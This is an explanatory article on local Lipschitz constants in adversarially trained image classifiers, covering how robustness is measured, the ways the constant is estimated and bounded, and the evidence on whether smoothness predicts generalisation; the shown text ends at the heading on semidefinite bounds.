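# Local Lipschitz smoothness and generalisation in adversarially trained networks

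## What is a local Lipschitz constant, and what would it mean for it to predict generalisation?

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If a function has constant L, then moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L times d. A local Lipschitz constant is the same limit for inputs near a particular one. Researchers study it in neural networks that classify images because an attacker can often turn a confident, correct answer into a confident wrong one by changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. A network whose outputs change slowly around its data should be harder to fool. Many researchers have also expected such a network to generalise better, meaning to perform better on data it was not trained on.

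An image classifier takes an input x, a list of pixel brightnesses usually scaled between 0 and 1, and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss ℓ, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true label y a low probability.

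### Attacks within a ball

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen to make the prediction wrong. A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may use any δ whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation radius, so the permitted inputs form a ball around x (a cube under ℓ∞). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.031.

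Finding the worst point in the ball exactly is out of reach for large networks. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. Under ℓ∞ each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x^t),y))\big)$$

The attacker computes which way each pixel should move to raise the loss, moves every pixel by α in that direction, and then applies Π, which moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of the ball. Ten or twenty steps are typical. To test whether the search gets stuck at poor local maxima, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient methods will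 not do much better, though they noted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack at a named radius. It is always an optimistic figure, because a stronger attack can lower it but not raise it. Clean accuracy is the share the network classifies correctly with no attack.

### Three ways to train against the attack

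Adversarial training (AT) puts the attack inside the training loop. For each example PGD looks for the worst perturbation, and the network then learns from the perturbed input:

$$\text{AT:}\quad \min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Robust self-training (RST) keeps a clean term beside the adversarial one. In the form that uses labelled data only, it is

$$\text{RST:}\quad \min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

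In the original method, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, first trained an ordinary network and used it to label 500,000 extra images. They then minimised a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses on both the original labelled images and the extra ones. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dropped the extra images so that every method they compared had the same data. Results for the two versions are not interchangeable, because the extra images accounted for much of the original method's benefit.

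TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also starts from the clean loss but adds a different penalty:

$$\text{TRADES:}\quad \min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The second term does not use the label y. It compares the network's prediction at x with its prediction at x′, the point in the ball where the two differ most. Only a flatter output across the ball reduces this penalty, and a larger β puts more weight on flatness. AT and RST encourage flatness less directly, because a network can also reduce their adversarial loss by favouring the correct class so heavily that the loss stays low despite a steep slope.

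Even TRADES does not penalise the Lipschitz constant itself. Its penalty depends on how far the output moves within the ball, whereas the constant is a ratio of output change to input change. If the output changed steeply near x but only by a tiny amount, the constant would be high and the penalty small.

### The constant, global and local

The local Lipschitz constant of a network f at an input x, for a ball of radius r, is the largest such ratio:

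$$L(x)=\max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|f(x')-f(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

A lower local Lipschitz constant means the network is smoother near x. The global constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, so it is always at least as large as the local one. Researchers usually estimate the local constant with a gradient search much like PGD, then average it over many data points to get the empirical Lipschitz constant.

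The local and global constants can differ greatly. For example, a score on the number line that equals −1 below −0.01, equals +1 above 0.01, and rises linearly in between has a global constant of 100, because of the steep stretch in the middle. Its local constant in a ball of radius 0.1 around x = 0.5 is zero. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, pointed out that an ideal robust classifier looks much like this, nearly constant over wide regions with sharp transitions between classes. The transitions determine the global constant, but few data points lie there. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than bounds built from global constants.

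The gain is not always so large. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) estimated both constants for an unregularised network from the largest gradients they could find, and the local constant increased the guaranteed radius by a factor of only about 1.13.

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure perturbations, as a linear example shows. Suppose a two-class classifier answers "positive" when the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ is above zero. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the score by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. Under ℓ2, the score changes fastest in the direction (3, −4), and the constant is that vector's length, √(9 + 16) = 5. Under ℓ∞, a perturbation of size 1 can move both coordinates by 1 at once, so the constant is 3 + 4 = 7.

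The point (0.6, 0.1) has score 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. To flip the label, an attacker must bring the score down to zero, which takes a perturbation of length at least 1.4/5 = 0.28 under ℓ2 or 1.4/7 = 0.2 under ℓ∞. Both limits are exact. Under ℓ∞, for example, lowering x₁ by 0.2 and raising x₂ by 0.2, which is the direction in which PGD would step, gives (0.4, 0.3), where the score is zero.

Multiplying the score by ten raises the constants to 50 and 70 and the score at the point to 14, but the safe distances are still 0.28 and 0.2. No prediction changes on any input, attacked or not. A Lipschitz constant therefore gives no information about robustness unless we compare it with the size of the score.

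### Margin and constant together

With many classes, the margin takes the place of the score. The margin m at x is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. Suppose that within a ball of radius r no single logit changes by more than L times the distance moved. After a perturbation δ inside the ball, the correct logit has fallen by at most L‖δ‖, and each rival has risen by at most L‖δ‖. The new margin is thus at least m − 2L‖δ‖, and the label cannot change as long as

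$$\|\delta\| < \min\Big(r,\ \frac{m}{2L}\Big)$$

The cap at r is needed because a local constant applies only inside its ball. A larger ball raises the cap but may include regions where the function changes faster, which would raise L. Hein and Andriushchenko choose the radius that gives the best result.

The factor of 2 depends on what L measures. If L bounds the ℓ2 length of the change in the whole logit vector, Tsuzuku and colleagues show that √2 is enough. Hein and Andriushchenko directly bound the change in the difference between two logits, so they need no factor. The linear example needed none for the same reason, since its score already serves as the difference between two logits. Yang and colleagues use the factor of 2 in their proof, where a constant of 1/r and a lead of 2 keep the label stable out to distance r.

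A small constant with a large margin guarantees a stable label. The label can also be stable when the constant is large, since the steepest change may favour the correct class. But a stable label can still be wrong. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that an extreme demand for smoothness makes a constant function the best solution, which is stable but useless because it gives every input the same output.

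### Three claims that go under one name

Saying that smoother networks "generalise better" can mean that they have higher robust accuracy on test data, higher clean accuracy on test data, or a smaller generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The clean gap is measured on unperturbed inputs and the robust gap on attacked inputs.

The margin rule gives a direct reason to expect a smaller local Lipschitz constant to improve robust accuracy, provided the margins do not shrink along with it. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Smoothness can reduce boundary error, but nothing in the argument prevents clean error from rising, and in their experiments it did. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031,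 they raised the weight on the TRADES penalty from 0.1 to 5. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, so whether the heavily penalised network generalises better depends on which accuracy is meant.

The expectation about clean accuracy needs its own argument, and there is at least one clear case against it. Raghunathan and colleagues fit a smooth curve to a few points from a staircase-shaped function. Fitted to those points alone, the curve is nearly straight and has a small test error. They then add slightly shifted copies of each point with the same target value, which is correct because each stair is flat. The curve becomes level at each training point but very inaccurate elsewhere, so adding correct examples raises the clean test error. This happens because there is too little data, and on CIFAR-10 they found that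 adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as the labelled training set grew.

The hope for smaller gaps has a different source again. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) derives bounds on the gap from the property that a test example similar to a training example has a similar error. A smooth network seems a natural candidate for having that property. But a small gap is no merit by itself, as three invented networks for a ten-class problem show (all figures in per cent or percentage points):

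| Network | Clean train | Clean test | Clean gap | Robust train | Robust test | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary training | 100 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, adversarial training | 98 | 84 | 14 | 90 | 46 | 44 |
| C, always gives the same answer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Network A misclassifies every attacked image in both the training and test sets, so its robust gap is zero. Network C has a local Lipschitz constant of zero everywhere and no gap of either kind. Network B has the largest gaps in the table, but it is the only network that is useful under attack. Real networks can behave like Network A. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues measured had a robust test accuracy of 0.00% and a robust gap of 0.00. Comparing gaps is informative only when the networks have similar training accuracy or when the accuracies are reported too.

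The robust gap is the difference between robust performance on training and test data at one point in training. Robust overfitting, which often appears alongside it, is a fall in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training while robust training accuracy keeps improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, their network's robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Stopping early avoids this loss. TRADES showed a similar decline. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found the effect much weaker at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255, and they still describe its mechanism as an open problem. Robust overfitting matters for any test of smoothness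 because a network's robust test accuracy depends on when training stopped.

### Predicting and causing

Each of the three claims has a weaker, predictive form and a stronger, causal one. In the predictive form, ranking a collection of trained networks by local Lipschitz constant would roughly reproduce their ranking by robust accuracy, clean accuracy or gap. In the causal form, changing a training procedure so that the constant falls would improve the result because the constant fell.

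*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that a measure meant to predict generalisation should rank networks correctly across a range of settings, because a good average can hide settings where the ranking fails. None of the 24 measures it examines ranks networks correctly in every setting. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of such measures, adds that a measure that captures the real cause of good generalisation should barely change when the optimiser or stopping rule is modestly changed, because these changes barely affect how well a network generalises.

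Causation is harder still to establish, as the rescaling example shows. Halving every logit of a trained network halves its local Lipschitz constant, measured on the logits, at every point, but leaves its clean accuracy, robust accuracy and generalisation gaps unchanged. So if smoother networks do generalise better, the explanation must involve something that varies with the constant, most obviously the ratio of constant to margin. The effects of real interventions are harder to interpret. A heavier TRADES penalty reduces the incentive to fit the clean labels while also flattening the output, and a later improvement or decline could come from either. To show causation, an experimenter would have to change the constant while holding the margins and training accuracy roughly fixed, or lower it by several unrelated means and find the same benefit each time.

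## How is the constant estimated by searching around a data point?

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, a paper on faster estimates, notes that computing a neural network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, which means that every known exact method becomes impractically slow as networks grow. For large image classifiers, researchers therefore usually search for large ratios of output change to input change and report the largest they find.

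### Climbing the ratio

Yang and colleagues measure the input change in the ℓ∞ norm and the output change in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all the outputs. Their empirical Lipschitz constant for n test points is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

They approximate each maximum with a PGD-like search for points that raise this ratio instead of the loss. For one test image x, the search runs as follows.

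1. Pick a starting point x′ close to x. It cannot be x itself, where the ratio is 0/0. Yang and colleagues do not say how they pick it, but a small random displacement is the usual choice.
2. Compute the gradient of the ratio with respect to x′, which shows how to change each pixel to make the ratio larger.
3. Move x′ in that direction by a step of ε/5. On CIFAR-10, where ε is 0.031, the step is 0.0062.
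4. If x′ has left the ball, move it back to the edge.
5. After ten steps, record the ratio.

The reported figure is the average of the recorded ratios over the test images. Ten steps of ε/5 add up to 2ε, the full width of the ball, so the search can reach any edge but has few steps to spare for changing direction.

The search relies mainly on the gradient. Documentation for the deel-lip software library, *deel.lip.utils module*, describes a simpler estimator that adds random noise to the input and measures how much the output changes, but warns that the result may be inaccurate in high dimensions. For example, suppose a score is the sum of the 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Raising every value by ε changes the score by 3,072ε, so the constant is 3,072. If the noise raises or lowers each value by ε at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by only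 about √3,072 ε, or 55ε. The noise estimate is then too low by a factor of about 55, whereas the gradient gives the worst direction immediately.

### The error is always on the low side

The search computes each ratio at an actual point in the ball, so the true maximum is at least as large as the best ratio found. The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the local constant, and its average over images is a lower bound on the true average. More steps or starting points can raise the estimate but not lower it. Stopping the search too early makes a network look smoother than it is, just as a weak attack makes it look more robust than it is.

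The search can fail completely. For example, a function of one input might be flat out to a distance of 0.02 from x and then rise with slope 100 to the edge of the ball at 0.03. At the edge the output has changed by 1, so the largest ratio is 1/0.03, or about 33. A search that starts next to x finds that the ratio and the gradient are both zero, so it has no direction to move in and returns a constant of zero.

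This would matter less if the search underestimated every network's constant by the same factor, because the networks' ranking would stay the same. But there is some evidence from adversarial attacks that the factor may differ between networks. Yang and colleagues tested robustness with ten-step PGD, and their appendix adds results for a stronger attack, which takes 20 smaller steps against each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowered the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network only from 43.51% to 42.11%. It lowered that of a network trained with local linear regularisation, a penalty on the curvature of the loss, from 22.05% to 14.58%. Under the ten-step attack, that network had been slightly ahead of one trained with gradient regularisation, a penalty on the steepness of the loss. Under the stronger attack it was behind (14.58% against 19.15%), so the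 shorter search had put the two in the wrong order. For the Lipschitz constant, Yang and colleagues give results only from the ten-step search, so the paper doesn't show whether a longer one would reorder the networks.

The search seems to be repeatable. The paper lists the constant separately in its results for each of the two attacks, and the two values differ slightly for three CIFAR-10 networks trained with RST: 20.67 and 20.61, 23.15 and 22.92, 23.80 and 23.95. These look like repeated estimates on the same networks, since the clean accuracies and clean gaps agree to two decimal places. The estimates vary by about 1% or less. But a search can make the same mistake every time, so this agreement is not evidence that the estimates are close to the true constants. The differences also do not reflect variation between training runs, because Yang and colleagues trained each network once.

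### The slope at a single point

Another approach is to measure slopes directly. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and its operator norm is the most that it can stretch any input change:

$$\|J(x)\|=\max_{u\neq 0}\frac{\|J(x)u\|}{\|u\|}$$

If both norms are ℓ2, the operator norm of J is its largest singular value. Power iteration can find this value without forming the full matrix. It starts with a random direction u, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the part with the largest singular value soon dominates. If the two largest singular values are 5 and 3, five rounds increase the first part relative to the second by a factor of (25/9)⁵, or about 165. Stopping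 early gives a value that is too low, so this estimate is also a lower bound.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, use a power method of this kind at each training point and report the root mean square of the norms. They explain what the Jacobian captures in a ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is linear inside each, so the Jacobian at x describes the whole region containing x. It contains no information about neighbouring regions, which may well lie inside the attacker's ball. In the one-dimensional example above, the Jacobian at x is zero. Gamba and colleagues call their figure a lower bound and use it to follow how smoothness changes as networks get wider, not to estimate the constant precisely.

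In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) start from the theorem that the Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs, but they then estimate it with the Jacobian norm without taking the maximum over inputs. This works for a linear function, whose Jacobian is the same everywhere, but for a network the estimate can be far too low.

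### Sampling slopes across the ball

A simple fix is to compute the Jacobian at many points and keep the largest norm. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) justify this in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*. Over an open convex region, such as the inside of a ball, the largest ratio between any two points equals the largest Jacobian norm in the region (for ReLU networks, with a suitable definition of the derivative at the kinks). Yang and colleagues always measure the ratio from the centre x, so their constant can be smaller than the two-point constant but never larger. In the one-dimensional example, their constant is 33, while the two-point constant is 100, the slope of the steep part.

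Nazarov and colleagues compare three ways to choose the sample points. One draws them uniformly from the region. Another cuts the region into equal boxes and draws the same number from each, which turned out to be no more accurate. Their own proposal samples adaptively, always drawing next from the box with the highest score

$$s_{\max}+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{s_n}}\;s_\sigma$$

Here s_max is the largest slope found so far in the box, s_n is the number of samples taken from it, s_σ measures how much those samples vary, t is the total number of samples so far, and c is a constant set by the user. The score is higher for boxes with steep slopes, and for boxes where the slopes vary a lot and few samples have been taken. From time to time the algorithm cuts the highest-scoring box in half across its longest side. In tests on small ReLU networks, with 30 newly trained networks at each depth and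 60,000 samples for each estimate, the adaptive method did better than both other methods.

It is doubtful how much of this advantage would carry over to photographs. In those tests the algorithm cut a box after 2, 4, 8, 16 samples and so on, so it made only 15 cuts in 60,000 samples. The ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the algorithm would leave nearly all of them uncut and would probably behave much like uniform sampling, which can easily miss the steep part of a function in such a space. If the steep part lies where 20 particular pixels have all moved more than two-thirds of the way to the edge in the right direction, a random point lands there with probability (1/6)²⁰, less than one in a thousand trillion. Gradient ascent can get there in a few steps if the slope leads that way.

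CLEVER, a robustness score that Lily Weng, Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to correct for what the samples miss. For CLEVER, Weng and Zhang's program *estimate_gradient_norm.py* (2017) computes the norm of the gradient of the difference between two logits at random points in the ball around x. The method groups these norms into batches and keeps the largest from each. Extreme-value theory predicts that if the gradient norm has a finite upper limit, these maxima should roughly follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which ends at that limit. CLEVER fits this distribution to the maxima and takes its endpoint as the local constant. It then divides the margin by this constant to estimate how far an attacker must move the input.

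The endpoint is an extrapolation, so it can be too high or too low. Strictly, only the raw samples give a lower bound on the local constant, although Yang and colleagues describe the whole method as a way to calculate one. In the main criticism, published in 2018, Ian Goodfellow argued that an estimate of a bound gives no guarantee, and that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a network. Gradient masking means that the gradients near an input are uninformative even though damaging perturbations exist close by. For example, a smooth score could be replaced with a fine staircase that follows it closely, with flat steps and steep rises that take up a billionth of the width. A million random samples would almost certainly all land on the flat steps, where the gradient is zero. CLEVER would then estimate that the whole ball is safe, although an attacker would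 need to move the input about as far as before. The ten-step search would probably do no better, because it needs a gradient to follow.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Two papers can both report an "empirical Lipschitz constant" and mean quite different quantities.

| Method | Input and output norms | Where it looks | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Balls around test points | Mean of the largest ratios found |
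| Gamba and colleagues | ℓ2 and ℓ2 | Training points, with no ball | Root mean square of the slopes |
| Nazarov and colleagues | Any pair | Any convex region | Largest slope found |
| CLEVER | Input norm of the user's choice; one logit difference | Ball around one input | Margin divided by the fitted limit on the slope |

The choice of norms alone can change the estimate substantially. For a network with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, the norm of the same Jacobian can be up to √30,720 (about 175) times larger with the norms Yang and colleagues use than with ℓ2 for both inputs and outputs. The factor depends on the network, so there is no fixed conversion.

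The radius also matters, because a larger ball can raise the true maximum but never lower it. Yang and colleagues set it to the usual attack radius for each dataset: 0.1 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class set of larger photographs. Their ordinarily trained networks have constants of 425.71 on CIFAR-10 and 32,228.51 on Restricted ImageNet. These two constants don't meaningfully compare the networks' smoothness, because the Restricted ImageNet network has a different architecture and four times as many input values, and its constant was estimated over a much smaller ball.

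Averaging the local Lipschitz constant over test images is reasonable for comparing training methods, but it hides outliers. A blog post on the work, UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness* (2020), defends averaging on the ground that the aim is a function that is smooth on average, even if a few points are exceptions. If 9,900 of 10,000 test images have a constant of 3 and the other 100 have a constant of 1,000, the average is about 13, the same as for a network where every image has a constant of 13. An attacker would treat those two networks very differently. The root mean square gives outliers more weight, and the maximum depends only on the largest constant.

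Finally, the estimate can depend on whether the search is run around training points or test points. Adversarial training flattens the network around the training images, but this flatness may not carry over to new ones. The constant measured at training points can therefore be low even if the network is much rougher around test points, which determine robust test accuracy.

### Logits, probabilities and scale

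Yang and colleagues do not say whether f is the vector of logits or the probabilities after softmax, but their figures are almost certainly for logits. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in ℓ1, so the ratio at distance d from x is at most 2/d. At the edge of the ball, that limit is 64.5 on CIFAR-10 and 400 on Restricted ImageNet, far below the 425.71 and 32,228.51 they measured. Larger ratios are possible closer to x. But for the ratio to average 32,228 with probabilities, the network would typically have to switch from certainty in one class to certainty in another within a distance of 0.00006, about a sixtieth of the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

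The estimates therefore depend on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the network's decisions. Ordinary training can change that scale a great deal. In a ReLU network without bias terms, making all the weights 10% larger multiplies the logits by 1.1 for every layer, or about 2.6 for ten layers. The formula that Abduweili and Liu derive for the expected constant grows in the same way, with the scale of the weights raised to the power of the number of layers. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, further training can still lower the cross-entropy loss by making the logits larger. These larger logits may partly explain why an ordinarily trained network has a very high constant.

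Switching to probabilities would not solve the problem. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the score, and at a score of 4 that factor is 0.018. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the decision boundary unchanged but brings the probability at the same point so close to 1 that its slope is practically zero, so an overconfident network would look smooth there.

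On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured a constant of 13.05 for TRADES with β = 6, about half the 26.23 for adversarial training. This may be partly because the TRADES network's logits are small, since the TRADES loss can reward shrinking them. Consider a two-class example in which the correct class's logit leads by 4 at x and by only 1 at the worst point in the ball, and measure the difference between the two predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as TRADES code usually does. The clean loss is 0.018 and the divergence is 0.241. Halving all the logits reduces the leads to 2 and 0.5, which raises the clean loss to 0.127 and lowers the divergence to 0.168. With β = 1, the total loss rises from 0.26 to 0.30, but with β = 6 it falls from 1.47 to 1.14. A large β can therefore reward halving the logits, which halves the Lipschitz constant but doesn't make the network more robust, because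 every predicted class stays the same.

The published results don't include margins, so they give only indirect evidence of how far this happened. The constant multiplied by ε limits how much the ten logits together can move within the ball. On average, this limit is about 0.81 for the adversarially trained network and 0.40 for TRADES with β = 6, if the search found the true maxima. An attack has to move the logits by at least the margin to overturn a correct answer. PGD did this on at least 40.0% of test images for the adversarially trained network and 35.9% for TRADES. If the movement had halved while the margins stayed the same, one would expect a bigger improvement. The margins probably shrank as well, though a few images with very large constants could produce a similar pattern.

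However, scale cannot be the whole explanation, because no rescaling would lift the ordinarily trained network's robust accuracy above zero. Scale also cannot explain why TRADES has higher robust accuracy than adversarial training (48.58% against 43.51%).

Dividing the margin m by the constant L at each point cancels the scale. The margin rule uses this same ratio, and Abuduweili and Liu use it to certify inputs. With the ℓ1 output norm, the rule doesn't need its factor of 2, because the norm already adds the fall in the correct logit to the rise in the rival logit. A researcher can report the average of m/L, or the share of test points where m/L exceeds ε. Dividing the average margin by the average constant takes less computation but is less informative, since the points with small margins may also have large constants.

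Normalising by the margin might also explain why some networks with lower constants are less robust. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out several such mismatches in Yang and colleagues' results. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has a constant of 2,144.66 and a robust accuracy of 79.90%, while gradient regularisation has a lower constant, 886.75, but a robust accuracy of only 62.14%. Larger margins in the TRADES network would account for this, but that is a guess without the margin values.

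A normalised measure has two drawbacks. First, if the search underestimates L, then m/L is too large, so it cannot guarantee a safe distance. Second, m/L estimates how far an attacker must move the input, which is very nearly what robust accuracy measures. A strong correlation between the two on the same test points would be expected almost by definition, and would do little to explain why some networks generalise better than others.

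## How can the constant be bounded or computed exactly?

Searching around a data point can prove a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. Proving that a network is smooth requires an upper bound, which must hold at every point in the ball around that data point. The upper bound that takes the least computation does not depend on the ball.

### The product of layer norms

A fully connected network alternates weight matrices with activation functions. Each matrix W stretches a change in its input by at most its operator norm, and ReLU never increases a difference. For a network with K weight matrices, the global constant L therefore satisfies

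$$L\le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\|$$

Under the ℓ2 norm, each factor is a layer's largest singular value, which power iteration finds quickly even for convolutional layers. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, extended this bound to any function that automatic differentiation can handle.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows why the product is usually too large:

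$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

This function is 0 up to x = 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, and then stays at 1, so its global constant is 1. The first layer multiplies x by the weights (1, 1), and the second layer combines the two units with the weights (1, −1). Both weight vectors have norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

The bound would be exact only if the first layer stretched inputs most in the direction to which the second layer is most sensitive. Here the first layer moves both units by the same amount, but the second layer is most sensitive to the units moving in opposite directions. The units' contributions cancel when both are on, and the slope is 1 when only the first is on.

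This mismatch compounds in deeper networks. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised case in which each matrix has one dominant singular value and the dominant directions are random. Each activation layer then makes the product bound too large by a factor of about π, so with five weight matrices, and four activation layers between them, the bound is about 100 times too large. Their improved bound, SeqLip, takes consecutive matrices in pairs and looks for the activation slopes between 0 and 1 that give each pair the largest norm. For the two-unit network, it maximises |s₁ − s₂| and gets the exact constant, 1.

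To test the bounds, they trained networks with 20 units per layer on two-dimensional data, where a grid search comes close to the true global constant. With four layers, the grid search gave 6.56, SeqLip gave 21.47 and the product bound was 33.04. With ten layers, the figures were 17.1, 2,463 and 19,248. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the results put the global constant between 108, the largest value found by random search, and 4.5 million, the product bound. For AlexNet, an early large image classifier, the product bound was 36 million.

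### Which units can change inside the ball

In a small ball, many units often stay on or stay off throughout. On the interval from 2 to 4, which is the ball of radius 1 around x = 3, the first unit's input lies between 2 and 4 and the second's between 1 and 3. Both units are therefore always on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1 and the local constant is 0. On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the first unit is always on and the second switches at 1. The network's slope is 1 − s, where s is the second unit's slope. It is at most 1, and this bound is also exact.

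Units that stay off are the easiest to use, because a method can delete them and recompute the product of norms. On the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 the second unit is off, and deleting it makes both norms 1, so the bound falls from 2 to the correct value of 1. Units that stay on help only if the method multiplies the matrices together before taking a norm. On the interval from 2 to 4 there is nothing to delete, so the product of norms is still 2, but multiplying the matrices first gives (1, −1) times (1, 1), which is 0.

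In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) build a local bound from the units that stay off. For each layer, they bound how far the output can move from its value at the centre of the ball, then use this to find units in the next layer that cannot switch on. They also give the other units a smaller factor where possible. For example, if a unit's input is −1 at the centre and can reach at most 1, its output changes from the centre by at most half as much as its input. The bound still multiplies one norm per layer, so for the two-unit network on the interval from 2 to 4 it would be 2.

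### Exact values for small networks

A network with n hidden ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own slope. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the global constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that even approximating the local constant is hard for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations. If the exponential time hypothesis holds (a standard conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the local constant for any positive c, where d is the length of a full description of the network. These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier.

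Jordan and Dimakis nevertheless compute the constant exactly for small networks, by turning it into a mixed-integer program:

1. Compute a range for every unit's input over the chosen region.
2. Give each unit a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, with linear inequalities that force it to match the sign of the unit's input.
3. Write out the gradient as backpropagation would compute it, multiplying by a at each unit.
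4. Have a standard solver find the input and the on–off pattern with the largest gradient norm.

For the two-unit network on the interval from −1 to 2, the gradient is a₁ − a₂. The constraints allow the patterns (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) but exclude (0, 1), because any x above 1 is also above 0. The largest gradient is 1.

Software can compute the wrong gradient at a ReLU's kink, where its input is zero. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library computes a slope of 2 at zero because it takes the slope of ReLU there to be 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost every ReLU network is free of this problem.

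The largest networks in their main comparison had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, and learned to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Over ℓ∞ balls of size 0.1, the exact method took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70. The other networks had ten inputs and 70 hidden units, and the region was the whole unit cube. The exact answers reveal the errors of other methods:

| Method | Result | Error, 1s against 7s | Error, synthetic data |
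|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope at random points | Lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% |
| Exact method with a allowed between 0 and 1 | Upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip, which passes ranges through the layers | Upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP, a semidefinite bound | Upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | Estimate | +120% | +99% |
| Product of norms | Upper bound | +213% | +997% |

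CLEVER's estimate was too low on one kind of network and too high on the other. LipSDP and SeqLip bound or estimate the global constant, so comparing them with a local constant overstates their error. The upper bounds also rank differently in the two columns, so a method's error on one problem is a poor guide to its error on another.

In a further experiment on synthetic data, the absolute errors grew during training, which is a problem for studies that use estimates to compare networks at different stages of training. The exact constant also rose during training under every method tested. Adversarial training with a single-step attack kept it lowest, while an ℓ2 penalty on the weights made it higher than training without regularisation did. This is direct evidence that adversarial training can lower the true constant, although only for a very small network.

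### Semidefinite bounds

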